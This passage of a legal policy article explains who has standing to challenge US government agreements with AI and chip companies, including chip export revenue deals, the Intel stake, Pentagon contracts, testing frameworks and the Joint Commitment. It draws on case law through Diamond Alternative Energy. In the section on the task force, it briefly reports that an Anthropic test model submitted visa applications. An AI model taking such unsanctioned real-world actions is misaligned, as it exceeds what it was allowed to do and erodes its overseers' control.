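# Who can challenge US government deals with AI companies when the companies agree to them

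## What is an executive AI deal, and why does the firm's agreement matter?

The US executive branch (the President and the departments and agencies under the President) governs much of the artificial intelligence (AI) industry through agreements with companies. An executive AI deal is any arrangement between the executive branch and an AI or chip company that the company accepts, whether or not it is a binding contract. Since 2025, such deals have covered chip exports, government shareholdings, military use of AI models and safety testing of new models. They seldom need a vote in Congress.

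A company's agreement to a deal changes who might challenge it in court. When an agency oversteps its powers, the dispute usually reaches a judge because the affected business sues. That business knows the facts, has money at stake and can pay lawyers. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman 2026) recounts that in late February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued in federal court in California. Hours after the designation, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced its own deal with the Pentagon, and it had no reason to sue. If OpenAI's contract broke a law or conceded too much, someone else would have to bring the case, and would first have to persuade a judge that they had enough at stake to sue.

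### Five kinds of deal

The deals differ mainly in what each side hands over.

- Money for export licences. In August 2025 the chip designers Nvidia and AMD won permission to sell AI chips to China again in return for 15 percent of the revenue, a bargain that Bauerle Danzman (2026), in *A Strategy of Extraction*, treats as the model for later ones.
- Equity stakes. In the same month the government took roughly a tenth of the chipmaker Intel.
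- Non-enforcement. On 20 January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to hold off enforcing the statute that banned the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. TikTok is an AI company only in the loose sense that it depends on a recommendation algorithm, but a President could make the same promise about any AI law.
- Procurement contracts. OpenAI's agreement of February 2026 sets the terms on which the Pentagon may use its models.
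- Voluntary testing and pledges. In September 2026 six companies promised the President that they would have their safety controls audited.

A procurement contract can set rules that would otherwise be set by statute. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed that the Pentagon's AI contracts must, within 180 days, permit "any lawful use". OpenAI's deal accepts that standard and takes its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons from existing law and Pentagon policy. After a public backlash, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an amendment under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. Tillipman objects that the government decides what those laws mean when it uses the system, and that the word "intentionally" may leave out surveillance that is a by-product of another task. OpenAI has not published the full contract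 or identified its legal form. If it is an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible type that falls outside the main federal procurement rules, then the two sides negotiated even the procedure for settling disputes.

### Testing agreements and the June 2026 order

In August 2024, before the current administration took office, Anthropic and OpenAI signed voluntary research and testing agreements with the Commerce Department unit now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI.

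NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can find out what a model can do without them. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow for testing in classified settings. Any improvements a company then makes to its product are voluntary.

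Google, Microsoft and xAI signed their agreements a day after The New York Times reported that the administration was considering tighter oversight of the industry. Engadget's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree* connects the signings to Anthropic's treatment by the Pentagon and finds it unsurprising that most companies would prefer a deal to a confrontation. That reading rests on the order of events, but it is plausible, and it suggests that the firms may have had less choice than the word "voluntary" implies.

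Trump gave testing a more formal basis on 2 June 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409. The White House had cancelled a first signing ceremony in May about three hours before it was due to start, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). David Sacks, formerly the President's AI adviser, had phoned that morning, reportedly to pass on a worry in the industry that voluntary review could turn into licensing.

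The signed text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of their hacking abilities. It also calls for a framework under which developers may ask the government whether a model in development qualifies, give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners.

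Two clauses of the order bear directly on lawsuits. Under section 3(c), nothing in the testing provisions authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. If a company complains about the framework, officials can therefore reply that it never had to join. Under section 5(c), a standard clause in executive orders, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so an outsider who thinks the testing too lenient cannot sue to make officials follow the order.

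How the framework operates is harder to establish. The White House announced on 3 August that it had finalised the document, but did not disclose the text, the testing metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still secret in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still asked which models it covered, and described it as a de facto licensing system. By then, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) had reported, citing unnamed sources, that reviews run within the Commerce Department had already included leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether companies in practice wait for the government's view before they release a model. If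 they do, the disclaimer in section 3(c) is accurate about the law but misleading about what happens in practice.

### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On 29 September 2026 Trump hosted the AI industry's leaders at the White House and published a document that he and six of them had signed. Its title is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, but Trump released it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using "super intelligence", his preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The other signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI,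 did not sign.

The commitment applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. The passages quoted in the Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) set out four steps for each company:

1. Run internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into systems.
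2. Empower an internal team to check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. Bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls.
4. Designate an independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from everyone involved in the other steps and to see that the company deals with what they find.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly on safety standards, and accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. There is no penalty for breaking the commitments, and Duball found in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced any means of enforcement. Trump himself called the commitments "morally binding". Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that he also likened the document to "a constitution"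 and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the document a start.

On 4 October, within days of the pledge, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to oversee it, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). It is led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as chair and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as a vice chair. The other vice chairs are Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, and Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon.

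The task force first acted after a State Department spokesman disclosed that an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force's leaders warned AI companies that "delayed notification" and "a failure to take responsibility" would "not be tolerated". None of the four steps obliges a company to notify the government of anything, so within two weeks officials were demanding more than the companies had agreed to when they signed.

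The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that it had also commissioned a study of AI risk from the President's science advisers. Clayton and the national cyber director took charge of a working group on the accord, and Michael took on designing an incident reporting system. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

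The September text had no dates, but in December the six companies agreed a timetable with the task force, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the independent board committee. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. This is still more follow-through than one would expect from a bare pledge. But each company hires the auditor that will judge it, and the officials who supervise the deal belong to the administration that made it.

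### Unlawful deals and lax deals

Critics of these deals tend to conflate two complaints. The first is that a deal is unlawful because it exceeds the executive's legal authority or violates a statute or the Constitution. The chip payments are the most obvious candidate, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and a 15 percent cut of export revenue looks much like one. The second is that a deal is lax, meaning that it requires too little of the firm or gives up enforcement, whether or not it is lawful. The Joint Commitment is open to this second complaint, but a President may ask companies to promise to hire auditors, and no statute requires him to attach a fine.

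Some deals are open to both complaints. Trump's promise over TikTok relieved a company of its obligations by setting aside a statute that the Supreme Court had upheld three days earlier.

A court can strike down an unlawful deal, but it can't rewrite a lax one to require more of the company. At most, it will usually check whether the agency had rational grounds for its decision. Someone who objects mainly that the Joint Commitment is too weak therefore needs Congress or a state legislature more than a court.

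### What a challenger has to show

A court can rule on a deal, even a plainly unlawful one, only if someone is entitled to sue over it. Suppose a federal agency runs a park where a café has to close at ten at night. The agency offers to let the café play music until three in the morning in exchange for a tenth of its revenue, and the owner gladly signs.

Standing is the requirement that a plaintiff show a concrete injury, caused by the challenged act, that a court can remedy. A woman whose bedroom faces the café has standing because she cannot sleep, the late permit is the reason, and a ruling against the permit would probably bring back the quiet. Lawyers call the causal link traceability and the prospect of relief redressability. If most of the noise came from a bar outside the park, she would have trouble showing either. A man 500 miles away who believes that agencies should not sell exemptions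 has no standing, even if he is right about the law.

She can also sue too early. A dispute must be ripe, meaning developed enough for a court to decide, and a judge will probably tell her to wait if the agency is still considering the bargain. She will usually also need a final agency action, which is an agency's completed decision with legal consequences. A signed permit qualifies, but a park ranger's informal assurance that music is allowed does not.

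That last requirement comes from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), the main statute under which people sue federal agencies. It allows a court to set aside an agency's action if it is contrary to law, beyond the agency's authority, or "arbitrary" and "capricious", which roughly means that the agency cannot give a sensible reason for it. The act does not cover the President's own actions, as the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992).

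If the agency had instead ordered the café to close at eight, the owner could sue once the order was final. The owner would have little trouble showing a right to sue, because the order would name the café and cost it money, and a ruling for the café would end the order. When the café has agreed to the terms, the owner is no longer a plaintiff, which leaves the neighbour, who has more to prove.

It can be hard to find an outsider who is able to challenge an AI deal in court. The danger from a poorly tested model falls on the public at large and may never materialise. The testing framework is secret and optional, so a challenger would struggle to point to a decision with legal consequences. The Joint Commitment creates no legal duties, and the President personally signed it for the government.

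### The case for governing by deal, and the case against

Officials have reasons for working this way. Kupor told Curi that the worst course would be to assume "a static set of knowledge" and build a regulatory scheme on it. Recent experience gives this argument some support. The chip export controls of October 2022 ran to hundreds of pages, and the Biden administration had to update them in 2023 and again in 2024. Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the AI principles of the House's task force. By contrast, the six companies' deadline for hiring auditors came about three months after signing.

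The developers also understand their models better than any agency does, and an evaluator who wants a version without safeguards depends on their cooperation. CAISI says its agreements were drafted to be flexible enough to keep up with the technology. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the pledge as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though one that leaves questions unanswered.

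Kupor and other officials also claim that outside audits and reports to the board carry consequences under securities law that rival ordinary regulation. They reason that a company risks liability for misleading investors if it tells them it has working controls when it doesn't. This incentive is real but narrow, because it punishes false statements to investors but not weak controls that a company describes honestly. Anthropic's leaked share prospectus warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu. Such a disclosure protects the company against shareholder claims but does not make any model safer.

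Opponents first object that the deals make policy unpredictable. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* sets out the complaint that the administration steers the industry company by company, with few published standards and outside the formal rulemaking process. Bauerle Danzman says that when market access depends on negotiation, firms move money from research to lobbying. Nvidia's spending on federal lobbying rose nearly sevenfold between 2024 and 2025. Other developments affecting Nvidia may explain some of that increase, but the incentive to lobby is clear. Bauerle Danzman acknowledges that the Biden-era rules were cumbersome but prefers them because companies and allied governments could plan around them.

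Tillipman objects on accountability grounds. A contract binds only its signatories, who can amend it without public deliberation, as OpenAI and the Pentagon did within days. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the risks.

The arguments for deals fit some of the five kinds much better than others. Speed and expertise are good reasons to test models by agreement while the science is still new, but they do little to justify the Treasury taking a share of Nvidia's sales. Flexibility also lets the government loosen terms as quietly as it can tighten them, because it doesn't have to write a rule to do either.

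Frazier and Rozenshtein want Congress to act, but when they reviewed a leaked draft of the June order, they still thought it was worth having. They conceded that early access would slow the companies that took part, and that giving officials a role in choosing "trusted partners" would let them pick winners. But they worried that without the order, access would be arranged through back channels on terms set case by case, an approach the former White House adviser Dean Ball has called "opaque and essentially lawless".

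## Can a firm sue over a deal it accepted?

A firm can usually sue over a deal it accepted, but signing weakens its case. It may lose its personal objections and its claim to a refund, although its agreement cannot make an unlawful deal lawful. Even an invalid deal stays in operation until somebody sues, and the firm that signed often has the clearest right to do so.

### What a firm gives up by agreeing

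Waiver means deliberately giving up a known right. Companies do this whenever they settle a dispute and promise not to sue, and courts generally hold them to that promise. A firm can also weaken its position by its conduct. In *Fahey v. Mallonee* (1947), members of a savings association challenged the federal law under which it was chartered. The Supreme Court ruled that they could not keep the law's benefits while challenging its conditions. The café owner would get a similar answer if, after playing music until three every night for a year, they challenged the requirement to hand over a tenth of revenue.

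The rule is stricter when the parties take their agreement to a judge. A party generally cannot appeal a judgment it consented to. In *Swift & Co. v. United States* (1928), meatpacking companies tried to escape a consent decree, a settlement that a court enters as its own order. The Supreme Court held that by consenting they had waived all but a few objections to legal errors in the decree, such as a lack of jurisdiction. Executive AI deals don't normally need a judge's approval, so this rule would matter mainly if the government and a firm settled a lawsuit.

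Under the voluntary payment doctrine, someone who pays a demand with knowledge of the facts, and without fraud or compulsion, usually cannot recover the payment just because the demand was illegal. In *Chesebrough v. United States* (1904), a man who had sold land bought federal revenue stamps for the deed and later asked for a refund, arguing that the tax was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court ruled against him because he had paid without protest. Congress has since allowed taxpayers to claim refunds without protesting first, but a company that pays under a side deal may not count as a taxpayer. Its safest course would be to pay under written protest, although this is awkward for a company that has just announced an agreement with the President.

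### Arguments that undo consent

A firm that pleads duress admits that it signed but says it had no real choice. Courts hearing contract claims against the government generally require the firm to prove that it accepted the terms involuntarily, that it had no alternative, and that the government's wrongful conduct put it in that position. The last point is usually the hardest to prove. Officials can bargain hard by threatening to do something they may lawfully do, such as buying from a competitor, without acting wrongfully.

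The Supreme Court took a strict view of duress in *United States v. Bethlehem Steel* (1942). The government claimed duress, alleging that the shipbuilder had exploited the country's needs in the First World War to obtain excessive profits. The Court answered that the government had other options, including taking over the shipyards. A firm also risks losing a duress claim if it delays, because it affirms the contract by continuing to accept the benefits after the pressure has lifted.

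The doctrine of unconstitutional conditions gives a firm a second argument that it can sue. Under this doctrine, the government may not use a benefit to pressure people into giving up a constitutional right, even if it is free to refuse the benefit. In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), a Florida landowner sought a permit to build on wetlands. Officials asked him to pay for work on public land elsewhere and denied the permit when he refused. The Supreme Court held that he could challenge the demand even though he had paid nothing.

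People who have accepted a government benefit can sometimes still challenge its terms under the unconstitutional conditions doctrine. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), organisations that received federal money to fight AIDS successfully challenged a requirement that they adopt a policy opposing prostitution. An AI developer could make a similar argument if a contract required it to stop criticising the administration. The doctrine is less help to a firm that has only made a bad deal, because the firm must identify a constitutional right that the government asked it to give up.

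### Why consent cannot create a power

*New York v. United States* (1992) concerned a federal law on radioactive waste whose terms the states had largely negotiated among themselves. New York's officials had supported the law, but the state later sued over a clause requiring any state that failed to arrange for disposal by 1996 to take ownership of the waste. Washington, Nevada and South Carolina, the states that already had disposal sites, objected that New York was attacking a bargain it had helped to make.

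The Supreme Court struck down the clause anyway. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor reasoned that the Constitution divides power between governments to protect individuals, so officials cannot give that protection away. She added that officials on both sides may favor an unlawful arrangement for selfish reasons, such as avoiding blame for choosing a waste site. The same principle applies when one branch of the federal government agrees to let another take over its powers.

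A company has even less authority to give away than a state does. It can waive its own objection to a payment, but it can't transfer Congress's taxing power to the President because it holds none of that power.

*Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Schor* (1986) distinguishes rights a party can waive from limits it cannot. William Schor filed a complaint against his broker with the commission, a federal agency, and wanted the agency to decide the broker's claim against him too. After he lost, the courts had to consider whether an agency could hear the broker's claim at all. The Supreme Court held that Schor had waived his personal right to have a federal judge decide it. But he could not waive the Constitution's limits on moving judicial work to agencies, so the Court examined whether those limits had been exceeded even though he had consented.

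Schor still lost. The Court found the agency's role narrow enough to be constitutional, partly because people chose to use it. So consent can matter even when it doesn't decide the case, since a judge may see a voluntary scheme as a smaller intrusion than a compulsory one. Officials defending the AI testing framework would probably argue this.

A company also takes a risk when it relies on a deal that officials had no power to make. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v. Merrill* (1947), Idaho farmers lost their wheat after a government agent assured them that their insurance covered it. The regulations excluded the crop, and the Supreme Court held that anyone dealing with the government must check that its agents are acting within their authority. A later administration could use the same rule to refuse to honor an unauthorized AI deal.

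### The AIG rescue

*Starr International v. United States* is the main precedent for a government stake that a company accepted. In September 2008 the insurer American International Group (AIG) was close to bankruptcy. AIG told the Federal Reserve Bank of New York on a Friday that it needed $13 billion to $18 billion, and over the weekend the figure passed $75 billion (Prost and Wallach, 2017, *Starr International Company v. US*).

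The following Tuesday, the Federal Reserve offered AIG a loan of $85 billion under section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which allows emergency lending. Besides interest and fees, the Fed required 79.9 percent of AIG's equity. The chief executive told the board that his own removal was also a condition, set by the Treasury Secretary. All but one of the directors thought the terms were better than bankruptcy, and the board accepted.

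Starr International, a large AIG shareholder controlled by AIG's former chief executive Maurice Greenberg, sued the government in 2011. It sought more than $20 billion for itself and other shareholders, over 274,000 of whom joined the case. Starr argued that section 13(3) allowed loans but did not allow the government to take shares in return.

Some of Starr's claims were derivative, meaning the shareholder sues on the company's behalf and the company receives any award. AIG is a Delaware corporation, and under Delaware law the directors decide whether the company sues. A shareholder must normally ask them to sue first, and may go ahead only if they wrongfully refuse or cannot judge the matter impartially. AIG's board refused, and the trial court dismissed the derivative claims in 2013. By then the government had sold all its AIG shares, so the board was not protecting its largest shareholder.

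Starr's other claims were direct, for losses that it said the shareholders themselves had suffered. The trial judge, Thomas Wheeler of the Court of Federal Claims, dismissed an argument based on unconstitutional conditions but held a 37-day trial on the rest. In 2015 he ruled that the government had committed an illegal exaction, meaning that it had obtained money or property without legal authority. Wheeler reasoned that the board's vote did not make the deal legal, because AIG had been at the government's mercy. But he awarded no damages, because the shares would have been worth nothing without the loan.

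Both sides appealed, and in 2017 the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that the claims over the equity belonged exclusively to AIG. It vacated Wheeler's finding of illegality without deciding whether it was correct. *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Francisco, Readler and colleagues, 2018) defended that result in the Supreme Court, which declined to take the case on 26 March 2018 (SCOTUSblog, *Starr International Company Inc. v. United States*).

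A trial judge ruled that the government had broken the law, but the shareholders still received nothing. They could not sue on AIG's behalf because its directors objected, or on their own because the injury was AIG's. There are good reasons for both rules, since a company could hardly function if any shareholder could reopen its contracts. But together the rules let AIG's directors decide whether a court would settle the limits of the Federal Reserve's powers.

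### The government's stake in Intel

In August 2025 the government agreed to pay $8.9 billion for about 433 million new Intel shares, just under 10 percent of the company. It paid $20.47 a share when the market price was nearly $25. The money came from grants, mostly under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, that the government had awarded to Intel but not yet paid out. Two weeks earlier, Trump had publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign.

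A challenger could adapt Starr's argument, because the CHIPS Act provides for grants, loans and loan guarantees to chipmakers but does not expressly direct the Commerce Department to buy their shares. The government would reply that the act gives the department wide latitude over the terms of its agreements. That reply is plausible, so the outcome is uncertain.

Intel would be the natural plaintiff, and it could make a better case for damages than AIG's shareholders did. AIG was hours from collapse when it took the loan, whereas Intel gave up shares for money the government had already largely promised it. But Intel had to meet conditions to collect the grants, and the new deal released it from profit-sharing and repayment terms attached to an earlier $2.2 billion, so a court might conclude that it had made a reasonable trade.

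Duress would be harder to prove. Trump's attack on Tan is evidence of pressure, but Intel would have to show that the pressure was wrongful and left it no alternative. Most claims against the federal government expire after six years, so Intel could in principle wait for a new President in 2029 and then sue. By then it would have spent the money and publicly welcomed the investment, so its duress claim would look weak.

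*Starr* is an obstacle for a shareholder who sues the government over the stake. Intel is also a Delaware corporation, and selling shares too cheaply harms the company first, so the shareholder would have to ask the directors to sue over a deal that Intel had accepted. The shareholder would then have to persuade a judge that the directors' refusal was wrongful or that they could not decide impartially. Trump's demand for Tan's resignation might support the argument that they were not impartial, but would not be enough on its own, because the other directors could still have made an independent choice. Stockholder suits against companies, such as those Nvidia has faced, raise different questions.

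### Anthropic's refusal

A firm that refuses a deal avoids most of these problems. Anthropic already had a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million when Hegseth told it on 24 February 2026 that it had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses" of its models. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply the models without its restrictions. Anthropic refused. Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

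Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March, because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes and Congress had assigned review under one of them exclusively to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In California, the company made five claims:

- The government had retaliated against its speech, in breach of the First Amendment.
- It had received no notice or hearing before its punishment, in breach of the Fifth.
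- The designation and the ban on contractors broke the APA, because they exceeded the statute and were arbitrary.
- Other agencies had imposed sanctions that no law authorised.
- Trump's order was ultra vires, meaning beyond any legal power.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a thin justification for the designation, a four-page memorandum written after two of the three measures were taken. The Pentagon had feared that Anthropic could disable its models during an operation, but undisputed evidence showed that the company could not access them once the military had them. Emil Michael, who had written the memorandum, told Amodei "I think we are very close here" in an email about a new contract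 the day after the formal designation.

Lin concluded that the government had wanted to make a public example of a critic. But Lin rejected the ultra vires claim, because Anthropic had mentioned the relevant statutes only in passing and not shown that the President clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. The judgment also left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

But Anthropic lost the case in Washington. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation, weighing what it called the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

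The two courts applied different definitions. The law in the California case covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, while the law in the Washington case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its use. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority thought good intentions irrelevant under this second definition, since Anthropic shapes how each new version of Claude behaves. The majority also rejected the free speech claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

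Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would likewise have to agree to the Pentagon's demands or risk a designation.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, since the court had overturned three major rulings for the executive since 2018. For now, Anthropic has defeated one designation and remains subject to the other.

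The majority's reasoning also affects firms that accepted a deal. If the Pentagon may lawfully exclude a company for refusing an essential term, a company that accepts the term to avoid exclusion will struggle to plead duress, because the threat was lawful. Congress could change this. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reported in July that a defence bill would prohibit designating American companies for declining contract terms.

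### Why firms with a case stay out of court

Many firms have more to gain from the deal than from winning in court. An exporter that persuaded a court to cancel its payments might find officials less willing to approve its next licence. Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* reports that Peter Harrell, a former National Security Council official, expected Nvidia and AMD not to challenge their chip payments because they had "agreed" to them.

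Contractors also have weak remedies. Tillipman explains that under ordinary procurement rules, a company in a dispute must usually keep working and seek money later. An "other transaction" agreement may not give it even that remedy. If the military used a model in a way the contract prohibited, a ruling might come months or years afterwards.

Fear of retaliation may also deter firms from suing. Anthropic told the California court that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for Food and Drug Administration work. Trade associations representing government contractors told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. In Washington, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but did so in their personal capacities.

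Anthropic survived suing the government. In the California case, the government pointed out that the company's valuation had risen and that it was still speaking freely, although Lin attributed this to the order that had suspended the measures. Officials continued to discuss joint work on Anthropic's Mythos model during the case. But even Anthropic kept making deals, and Amodei signed the Joint Commitment four days after the company lost in the D.C. Circuit.

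## Which outsiders are injured enough to sue the government?

If the firm that signed a deal won't challenge it, an outsider has to establish standing. Businesses that lose money can usually do this more easily than people who worry about safety. The firm's consent makes standing harder to prove for both groups, because the harm depends on the firm's own choice.

### The three-part test

The modern test comes from *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). The Endangered Species Act requires federal agencies to consult wildlife officials before they fund projects that might harm protected animals. The Interior Department decided that this duty did not cover projects abroad, and conservation groups sued. Two of their members had visited the habitats of crocodiles in Egypt and of elephants and leopards in Sri Lanka, and hoped to return some day. The Supreme Court held that a vague hope of returning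 was not enough to let them sue. Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion set out the three-part test that courts still use. The plaintiff must show a personal injury that has already happened or is imminent, a causal link between that injury and the challenged conduct (traceability), and that a court ruling would likely remedy the injury (redressability). Scalia added that the test is much harder to meet when the plaintiff objects to how the government treats someone else.

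Consent affects traceability and redressability most. The café's neighbour can show both because cancelling the late permit would stop the noise. But suppose the agency had only accepted the owner's promise to measure the noise once a month. If a judge cancelled that agreement, the measurements would end and the café would be just as loud.

AI deals also differ in whether cancelling them would stop what the company is doing. Nvidia cannot ship restricted chips to China without a licence, so a court could stop the sales by cancelling it. The companies that signed the Joint Commitment could lawfully have trained the same models without it, and striking it down would leave them with fewer restrictions.

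### Harm that passes through the firm's choice

In *Simon v. Eastern Kentucky Welfare Rights Organization* (1976), poor patients challenged a 1969 Internal Revenue Service decision that relaxed what hospitals had to do to keep their charitable tax exemption. The IRS had previously expected a charitable hospital to treat people who could not pay, as far as its finances allowed. Under the new rule, a hospital could keep its exemption while doing less, for example by opening its emergency room to everyone. Hospitals had turned some of the plaintiffs away. The Supreme Court accepted that this harmed them, but thought it speculative whether the hospitals had acted because of the new rule or for their own reasons. A hospital might also give up the exemption rather than treat more patients free of charge.

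A challenge to a lax AI deal would run into the same difficulty. Suppose criminals use an AI model to break into a hospital's records, and the hospital blames officials for accepting weak safety commitments from the developer. The hospital has a real injury, but it would have to show that the developer would have accepted stricter terms and that those terms would have prevented the attack.

The D.C. Circuit applied similar reasoning in *National Wrestling Coaches Association v. Department of Education* (2004). Universities had cut men's wrestling teams, and coaches blamed federal guidance on sex equality in sport. The court thought it speculative that the universities would bring the teams back if the guidance were withdrawn. It distinguished cases in which the government authorises something that would otherwise be illegal. Outsiders have a better chance of being allowed to sue in those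 cases, which favours challengers to an export licence over challengers to a pledge.

In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users sued over Biden administration officials' informal pressure on platforms to remove what the officials considered misinformation about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled against them by six votes to three. The platforms had begun restricting such posts before the officials intervened and often used their own judgment afterwards, so the majority required each plaintiff to connect particular restrictions to particular officials. The plaintiffs also wanted an order against future pressure, but most of the contacts between officials and platforms had ended by the time they sued. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought at least one user had shown that White House pressure led Facebook to restrict her.

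An outsider who claims that officials pushed an AI company into a harmful deal must therefore show that the company had less choice than either side admits. Strong pressure can be enough to link the government to the injury. In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the Supreme Court let ranchers challenge a wildlife report that another federal agency was technically free to ignore, because the report had a powerful coercive effect on that agency. But the company usually has the best evidence of pressure, and it has called the deal voluntary and wants to stay on good terms with the officials.

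In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors who opposed abortion sued the Food and Drug Administration for relaxing its rules to make the abortion pill mifepristone easier to obtain. They neither prescribed the pill nor took it, but argued that they might have to treat women who suffered complications. The Supreme Court unanimously found this injury too remote for them to sue, partly because federal law already lets doctors refuse to take part in abortions. Justice Brett Kavanaugh asked where such claims would end, and gave the example of firefighters suing over relaxed building codes. A court would also find the injury too remote if an emergency planner sued because officials had accepted weak biosecurity tests from an AI developer.

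The Court also held in *Alliance* that an organisation cannot create its own injury by spending money to oppose a policy. An AI safety group therefore can't rely on what it spent analysing the Joint Commitment and campaigning against it.

### When the firm's reaction is predictable

Outsiders have a stronger case when the firm's response was easy to predict. In 2022 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reinstated its approval of California rules that required carmakers to cut their fleets' average emissions and build a certain share of electric cars. Seventeen other states had copied the rules in whole or part. Petrol and ethanol producers sued, although the rules did not regulate them. The D.C. Circuit dismissed the case, but the U.S. Supreme Court revived it by seven votes to two in *Diamond Alternative Energy, LLC v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2025).

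The parties disagreed about what carmakers would do if the court struck down the rules. California argued that they would keep making electric cars because customers wanted them. Its expert said that carmakers were already selling more of the required vehicles than the state demanded, and Ford, Volvo, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen said that they had no plans to abandon their investments. If California was right, winning the case would not increase the fuel producers' sales.

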